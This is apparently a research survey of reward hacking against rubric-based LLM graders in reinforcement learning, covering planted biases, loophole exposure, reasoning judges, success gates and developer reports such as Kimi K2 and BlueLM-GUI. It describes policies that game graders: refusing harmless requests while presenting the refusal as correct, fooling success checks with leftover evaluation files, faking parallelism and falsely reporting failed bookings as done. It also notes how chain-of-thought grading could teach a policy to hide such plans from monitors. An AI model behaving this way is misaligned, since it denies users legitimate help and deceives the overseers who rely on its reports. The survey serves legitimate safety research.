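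Hiding half the criteria raised Sonnet's average score over updates 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak. The ordinary science run had peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the late average with criteria hidden, so stopping at that peak would have helped far more. Giving extra weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differed produced slightly lower scores than the plain sum, with 27.0% in medicine. Each set-up had one training run.

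### Planting a bias and waiting for the policy to find it

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which of a grader's preferences a policy is exploiting, or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (not the group behind *OSWorld-Pro*), describe a grader's score as a sum of three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

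Hacking means that the part of the reward that comes from grader bias grows while quality stays level or falls. To make this bias visible, the experiments include a planted one. One grader marks the answer against the rubric, and a second adds 0.5 if it finds a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The first grader's score is the measure of quality, although that grader also has natural biases.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with four planted biases on each of two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, which tests instruction following. Six of the eight runs produced hacking. They dated its onset to the first update at which the rewarded score had clearly separated from the quality score and the feature was common among high-scoring answers:

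| Planted preference | Dataset | Onset (update) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone (good wishes) | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed layout | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio describes the first 60 updates, before any hacking. It is the odds that a good answer contains the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does. A ratio near 1 means that the feature is about equally common in both. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so training for quality discouraged it at first, which may explain why the policy took so long to exploit it. This pattern is plausible but not established, because the evidence comes from only six runs of one small model.

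The damage also varied by bias. Training with the self-praise bias lowered the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. With the other two biases that the policy exploited on HealthBench, the score rose slightly.

Wang and colleagues then built an agent that searches training logs for the onset of hacking. It reads the questions, rubrics, answers and rewarded scores, but not the separate quality scores. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut, counts how often it occurs and narrows down when it became common. The best version's estimates of the onset were off by a total of 120 updates over the six runs. General coding agents were off by 198 to 420, and monitors that examined each step in isolation failed to raise an alarm in three runs. The comparison covers only runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't show how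 often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Predicting which weakness comes first

Even a grader's worst weakness is harmless if the policy never produces answers that exploit it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026; not the Lyu of *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*) define exposure, for a given kind of worthless answer, as how often the policy produces it times how often the grader accepts it.

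Suppose one update uses 256 answers, and 4% of them are a kind of worthless answer that the grader accepts 60% of the time. About 6 of these earn a reward per update. If another worthless kind makes up only 0.3% of the answers but is accepted 90% of the time, fewer than one earns a reward per update on average. The researchers expected policies to exploit the first kind sooner, even though the grader is worse at catching the second.

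The experiments used a 1.5B model trained on mathematics problems, with graders that compare its answer with the correct one. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the kind of exploit with the highest exposure came first. The kind that the grader accepted most often came first in only 6 of those runs. A grader's ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. Of two related graders, the more accurate one was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, and the less accurate one in one of three.

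The policy hardly ever wrote such answers on its own (19 times in 174,760). Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on data that contained them, and runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation in 300 updates. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which weakness a policy exploits first, but not about how often hacking begins naturally.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a worthless answer that the grader accepts may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. The advantage of such an answer was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

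### Graders that reason before they mark

Letting the grader reason at length makes it more accurate, so it might also be harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on general chat requests. They trained small graders to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's 0-to-9 scores, trained policies for up to 1,200 updates with those graders as the reward, and checked the resulting policies with gpt-oss-120b itself.

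Every policy trained with a grader that did not reason ended up with high marks from its own grader and falling marks from gpt-oss-120b. Larger graders only delayed this. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised a 14B grader's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but the policies trained with that grader still hacked it.

The policies trained with reasoning graders earned high marks from gpt-oss-120b, but the best-scoring policy had learned to refuse harmless requests and add text that presented the refusal as correct. It did this in all of the roughly 100 examples the researchers inspected. The method also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Adding warnings to gpt-oss-120b's instructions did not help.

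This result weakens the case for using a stronger model as the reference. The reasoning graders were trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so a trick that worked on them was likely to work on it too. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel had no such link to their graders, though one panel member, GPT-5.4, comes from the same company as both graders. Their strong grader was also gpt-oss-120b, and its exploitation rate stayed steady over a run of about 475 updates, but the sharp rise in the chat experiment came only after 700 to 1,000. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but a flat error rate early in training doesn't rule out a later rise. Reading a few dozen of the chat policy's answers would have exposed the problem.

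### What a success gate blocks

None of these experiments combined a rubric with a success signal from a program, so the effect of a gate has to be worked out from the formulas. A gate clearly stops a policy from earning any reward by persuading the grader that a failed task succeeded. The exploited answers in Lyu and colleagues' experiment were all wrong, and a program that compared them with the correct number would have given them zero. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaced such a program with a small LLM grader on school mathematics problems, and the grader's score rose sharply while actual accuracy peaked early.

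The gate offers no such protection when every rollout in a group succeeds, because the checklist score then determines the update. Suppose three of four successful Vienna rollouts deserve a checklist score of 0.8, and the fourth deserves 0.6 but gets 1.0 from the grader by padding its final message. The fourth rollout's advantage becomes +1.73 instead of −1.73, with either the plain or the bounded product. In the Scale AI study, the grader's score determined the update in every group.

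A gate also relies on the success test, which an agent may be able to fool. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), some agents could read files left from earlier evaluations and passed all 47 contract-analysis tasks. The score was 68.1% with those files and the tools removed. That system improved its agents by rewriting their instructions rather than by reinforcement learning, but a success gate based on the same test would have opened every time.

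A process rubric could catch such an attempt, depending on how much the checklist counts. In this example, one rollout tricks the booking check and the grader notices, giving it a checklist score of 0.2. Another succeeds honestly with 0.8, and two fail:

| Rollout | Plain product | Advantage | Bounded product, $k=0.2$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricks the check | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.84 | +0.86 |
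| Honest success | 0.80 | +1.68 | 0.96 | +1.13 |
| Failure (each) | 0 | −0.76 | 0 | −1.00 |

The plain product slightly discourages the trick, while the bounded product clearly rewards it. A small $k$ limits both what a policy can gain by deceiving the grader and how much reward the grader can take away when it detects cheating. If the successful honest attempt had also failed, the trick would have earned the only reward in the group and an advantage of +1.73 under both formulas. Lyu and colleagues cite a similar finding from CATCH, a study that planted loopholes in coding tasks and found that the difficulty of earning the reward influenced when hacking emerged.

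A developer can let a serious violation cancel the whole reward, as in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, if the grader rarely flags violations that didn't happen. A program can also limit the grader's score directly. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for tool-using agents, caps the score at 0.2 if the answer shares no words with the documents the agent retrieved. This limits the reward for the crudest fabrications, but an answer could avoid the cap by repeating a single word from the documents.

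### How far this applies to agents

Agents exploit process rewards during training. In Gated Reward Accumulation, the ungated policy collected step rewards without submitting anything, and ParaAgent's process score did harm without its gate. Programs computed the process reward in both cases, so these experiments don't test whether agents learn to deceive an LLM grader. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures exploits by agents with tools and compares related models to study the effect of reinforcement learning, but it evaluates models only after training.

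The grader errors that made hacking possible in the Scale AI study also occur with agents. The checklist grader in *Odysseys* passed 19% of unmet criteria on web tasks, compared with roughly 14% in medicine and 28% in science for GPT-4o-mini. The tasks and policies differ, so the outcome may differ as well. But the 92% accuracy that *Odysseys* reports on fixed trajectories is not enough to show that a grader is safe for training.

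Some exploits should be harder for an agent than for a model writing a single answer. Unlike a single answer, which the policy writes in full, a trajectory includes tool outputs that the agent normally cannot change. A grader that checks the booking tool's response therefore has better evidence than one that reads the agent's summary. Padding also uses up an agent's steps, whereas adding a paragraph to a single answer has almost no downside until the answer reaches its length limit.

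Rubrics for agents are probably also biased towards presence criteria, which check that the agent did something. "The agent compared three hotels" and "the agent confirmed the dates" are easy to write and grade, but an agent can satisfy both by doing unnecessary work. An item such as "the agent made no search that repeated an earlier one" discourages such work. A program can check that item by comparing the tool calls, so the result doesn't depend on an LLM grader's judgment.

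## What developers report about rubric rewards in released models

Most of the training runs described so far used policies of 1 to 36 billion parameters, and researchers designed them to test a method. Companies that release models want a better model, and they change the data, the starting model and the reward together. Their technical reports can show that a rubric reward is in use and feasible at that scale. They are much weaker evidence that the rubric improved the model, because they seldom include a run without the rubric. Nearly all the figures below come from the developers, and no outside party has checked the training runs.

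### Kimi K2: a model that ranks its own answers

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, described an early version of rubric training at scale in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters. Where a program could check the result, as in mathematics and software, Moonshot used the program. For open-ended requests such as creative writing, the model judged its own work:

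1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. Kimi K2, acting as the critic, compares the answers in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them.
3. The ranking provides the reward.
4. On tasks that a program can check, the policy's latest attempts and their results become new training data for the critic.

The core rubrics ask for clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. To prevent reward hacking, Moonshot also prohibited answers from opening with a compliment to the user or explaining why they are good. Staff wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. None of these rubrics works as a gate, because the critic may weigh even those marked as mandatory against its own preferences.

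Step 4 addresses a weakness of fixed graders, which have to judge a policy that keeps changing. The critic learns from results in mathematics and code which solutions were correct. Moonshot expects this to improve the critic's judgment of open-ended answers too, but reports no measurement of that. The critic also shares the policy's blind spots, so it may accept the policy's factual errors.

Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may make the model sound more certain than it should, because they penalize disclaimers and hedging and favour a single clear recommendation.

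Moonshot used rubrics to filter Kimi K2's agent training data before reinforcement learning began. It collected more than 3,000 real tools, generated more than 20,000 synthetic ones, and had language models play the users and simulate the tools. Each task came with a rubric that listed the success criteria, the expected tool use and checkpoints. An LLM judge applied the rubric as a hard gate, so only trajectories that met the success criteria entered the fine-tuning data. Moonshot reports neither the judge's error rate nor the share of trajectories it rejected. For software tasks, the company ran real tests in sandboxes instead.

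In July 2025, the finished model ranked fifth on LMSYS Arena, a public leaderboard, after more than 3,000 blind user votes. Those votes compare whole models, so they can't separate the effect of self-grading from the effects of data and model size.

### Kimi K2.5: graders on top of program checks

Half a year later, Moonshot extended its graders to agents. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), programs reward the outcome of agent tasks with verifiable solutions. Moonshot adds LLM graders "on top of verified reward signals" for coding agents, search agents and agents that produce finished artifacts. These graders judge helpfulness, level of detail, visual quality and strict instruction following, among other things. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics so that the policy does not adapt to a single one.

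The smaller experiments studied this combination of success signal and rubric, but Moonshot's description of the graders includes no formula for it. "On top of" could mean a sum, a bounded product, or grading only the attempts that passed. Only the sum would let the policy learn from groups in which every attempt fails. The description also doesn't include the graders' error rates or a comparison with a run that used only verified rewards.

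Like Dr. GRPO, Moonshot's training objective for both Kimi models subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a small grading error among nearly equal attempts stays small.

Moonshot does publish a multiplicative gate, but it concerns length. The method, called Toggle, alternates between two phases. In one, the reward is unchanged. In the other, attempt $i$ receives

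$$\tilde r_i = r_i \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\,\bar r < \lambda \ \text{ or } \ \ell_i \le b\,\big]$$

where $r_i$ is the ordinary reward, $\bar r$ is its average over the attempts at the task, $\ell_i$ is the attempt's length in tokens, and $b$ is a budget. Moonshot sets $b$ once, at the start of training, from the lengths of correct attempts at the same task. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct and two exceed the budget. Without the gate, all eight rewards would be 1 and the policy would learn nothing. With it, the average falls to 0.75, so the six short attempts get an advantage of +0.25 and the two long ones −0.75.

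The threshold $\lambda$ exempts problems that the policy does not yet solve reliably from the budget, because a length limit could prevent the policy from solving them. Moonshot alternates the phases because models trained under a constant budget later failed to benefit from more tokens. In a test on the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, the method shortened output by 25% to 30% on average with a negligible effect on performance. Like the results for GR³, this is evidence for gating a length penalty but not for gating a rubric score.

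Moonshot AI used a sum of rewards for its Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator assigns parts of a task to subagents. *Kimi K2.5*, the company's web page about the model, lists three components: the outcome of the whole task, a reward for starting subagents, and a reward for subtasks that the subagents complete. The second is included because the orchestrator otherwise tends to settle into doing everything with a single agent. But the orchestrator can exploit this reward by raising the measures of parallelism without getting more done. Moonshot calls this "spurious parallelism", classes it as reward hacking, and uses the third component to counter it.

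ParaAgent's ungated process score had a similar weakness, which its designers addressed with multiplicative gating, whereas Moonshot added another reward term. An orchestrator that fails the main task can still earn both auxiliary rewards while they carry weight, for instance by handing out easy subtasks. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3 with its own technical report, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), so Moonshot's current rewards may differ.

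### BlueLM-GUI: a reward for phone agents

The phone maker vivo discloses much more about its reward in vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (September 2026), which covers an agent that operates phone apps by tapping, swiping and typing. The model has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. In reinforcement learning, it practised more than a thousand instructions on emulators and hundreds of real phones, with eight attempts per instruction and at most 20 steps per attempt.

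An LLM judge reads the goal, the agent's outputs and actions, and the screen at every step. It does so several times, and the majority verdict counts. The reward gives equal weight to progress and efficiency:

$$R = 0.5\cdot\frac{N_{\text{done}}}{N_{\text{nec}}} + 0.5\cdot\frac{N_{\text{nec}}}{T}$$

Here $N_{\text{nec}}$ is the number of sub-goals the judge counts as necessary, $N_{\text{done}}$ is how many the agent reached, and $T$ is the number of steps it took.

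Suppose the Vienna trip has four necessary sub-goals in a travel app: choosing the flights, choosing the hotel, checking the total and asking the user. An agent that reaches all four in eight steps earns $0.5 \cdot 4/4 + 0.5 \cdot 4/8 = 0.75$. The table compares this with other attempts:

| Attempt | Sub-goals reached | Steps | Progress half | Efficiency half | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes directly | 4 of 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
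| Finishes with detours | 4 of 4 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Stops halfway | 2 of 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Gives up at once | 0 of 4 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The attempt that stops halfway earns as much as the direct success and more than the slow success. Giving up at once earns the most, because the efficiency half of the reward has no upper limit and does not depend on success.

The printed formula is probably not quite what vivo ran. The accompanying explanation describes efficiency as a measure of how many of the agent's steps were needed, which would be a share of at most 1. The trained agent also evidently didn't learn to quit, since reinforcement learning raised its success rate on the easier of vivo's two benchmarks from 74.9% to 82.0%. Capping the efficiency ratio at 1 would lower the last reward in the table to 0.5, below the reward for any completed attempt. The third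 reward would stay at 0.75, so an efficient failure could still match or beat a success.

A gate on completion would fix this. With $s=1$ for a finished task and 0 otherwise, the reward $s\,(0.5 + 0.5\,N_{\text{nec}}/T)$ is the bounded product with $k=0.5$. It keeps the first two rewards in the table and sets the other two to zero. The usual drawback of a gate is that groups without a success give no signal, but that would matter little here because vivo already discards groups whose success rate falls outside a useful range and fills gaps with earlier successful attempts.

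vivo does apply gates when it evaluates the agent. An unfinished task earns nothing, on the grounds that getting most of the way there is worth nothing to the user. An agent that passes a decision about money or private data without handing control to the user fails, even if it appears to have completed the task. The training formula contains neither rule. During training, a separate safety system blocks actions that involve money or private data.

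### One judge, asked several times

The same judge rates each step +1 if it was necessary, 0 if it was harmless but useless, and −1 if it took the task off course. vivo normalizes these ratings within the attempt and adds them, with a weight of 1, to the advantage of the whole attempt. This keeps the outcome's influence, like the step-credit methods that did not collapse, but it can make a single rating extremely powerful. If the judge rates 19 of 20 steps as necessary and one as useless, the spread is about 0.22, and the useless step gets

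$$\frac{0 - 0.95}{0.218} \approx -4.36$$

The largest advantage a whole attempt can have in a group of eight is 2.65, so a single "harmless but useless" rating can make the update discourage a step even in the group's best attempt. If the judge rates every step of an attempt as harmful, each rating equals the mean and the step term is zero.

Repeated judging reduces random errors like these. If a judge gets a verdict wrong 10% of the time, and its errors are independent, a majority of five verdicts is wrong only about 0.9% of the time. But five verdicts from the same model will repeat any mistake that comes from misunderstanding the app. In the measurements of self-preference, even voting across model families left shared errors in place, and repeated use of one judge offers less variety.

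vivo tested a change to the judging on its harder benchmark, MobileGUI-VBench:

| Judging during training | Readings per attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict, with rules under which any one condition was enough | 1 | 72.52% |
| Separate conditions, each tied to a particular screen, all required | 5 | 77.42% |

The company attributes the 4.9 points to measuring the same objective more accurately. But three things changed together: the split into conditions with designated screens, the requirement that all of them hold, and the number of readings. Requiring all conditions where one used to be enough also changes which attempts count as successful, so the change is partly to a stricter objective. This requirement is equivalent to multiplying the verdicts, although vivo does not explain how the result enters the reward formula. The benchmark has 150 tasks, so the gain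 corresponds to about seven of them, and the choice of tasks alone gives each score a standard error of about 3.5 points.

A more convincing comparison comes from two vivo training runs that started from the same model. One used attempts collected in advance and ended at 73.9%, a point below where it started. The other used new attempts carried out on phones and reached 82.0%. This supports training the policy on the results of its own actions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward formula, because there is no run with success as the only reward and no run with a gate.

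vivo also built MobileGUI-VBench itself, partly from failures of its own models, and uses language models to judge it. AndroidWorld, a public benchmark that programs grade, gives more independent support for the system as a whole. The base model scores 71.1% there and the finished agent 84.9%. Between the two came pre-training on 15 billion tokens and fine-tuning on 5 billion, so the reinforcement learning reward accounts for an unknown part of the gain.

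Other phone-agent developers use different kinds of graders. In its overview of related work, the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* contrasts Xiaomi's RealMobile benchmark, which checks live apps with programmed rules, with MobileWorld-Real, which relies on several model judges. Both are evaluation methods, and we can't tell from them what reward either developer used in training.

### Keeping the reasoning from the grader

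BlueLM-GUI's judge reads the agent's reasoning at each step along with its other outputs. OpenAI aims to avoid this in its own training by having graders score what a model does but not its chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an action or answer.

The reason is that OpenAI also monitors the chain of thought for misbehaviour, both in training and after release. Suppose the reasoning in Vienna rollout D contains the sentence "The booking failed, but I will report it as done." A monitor can catch the false report from that sentence. If a grader also reads the sentence and lowers the reward, training makes the sentence less likely, but not necessarily the false report. The policy could learn to make the false report without writing down the plan, which would leave the developer with less evidence of the misconduct.

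OpenAI has not always kept to this policy. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had seen chains of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for recent models. OpenAI judged that its evidence made these incidents less worrying, but it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. It has kept the policy and is working to prevent further accidents. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with the analysis after discussions with OpenAI staff. This outside review makes the disclosure an exception among those described here, although reviewing a company's analysis is not the same as independently repeating its experiments.

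Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes the policy's direct incentive to write reasoning that the grader would score highly, but training still affects the reasoning. In basic GRPO, every token of a well-rewarded attempt becomes more likely, including its reasoning tokens.

A grader can check much of a process rubric without seeing the agent's reasoning. In the Vienna checklist, it can verify the flights, the hotel nights, the reported prices and the user's consent from tool calls, tool outputs and messages. Only the item about adding up the full price is difficult, because the agent might do the sum in its reasoning. The developer can reword that item to require a calculator call or a total in the message to the user, either of which the grader can see.
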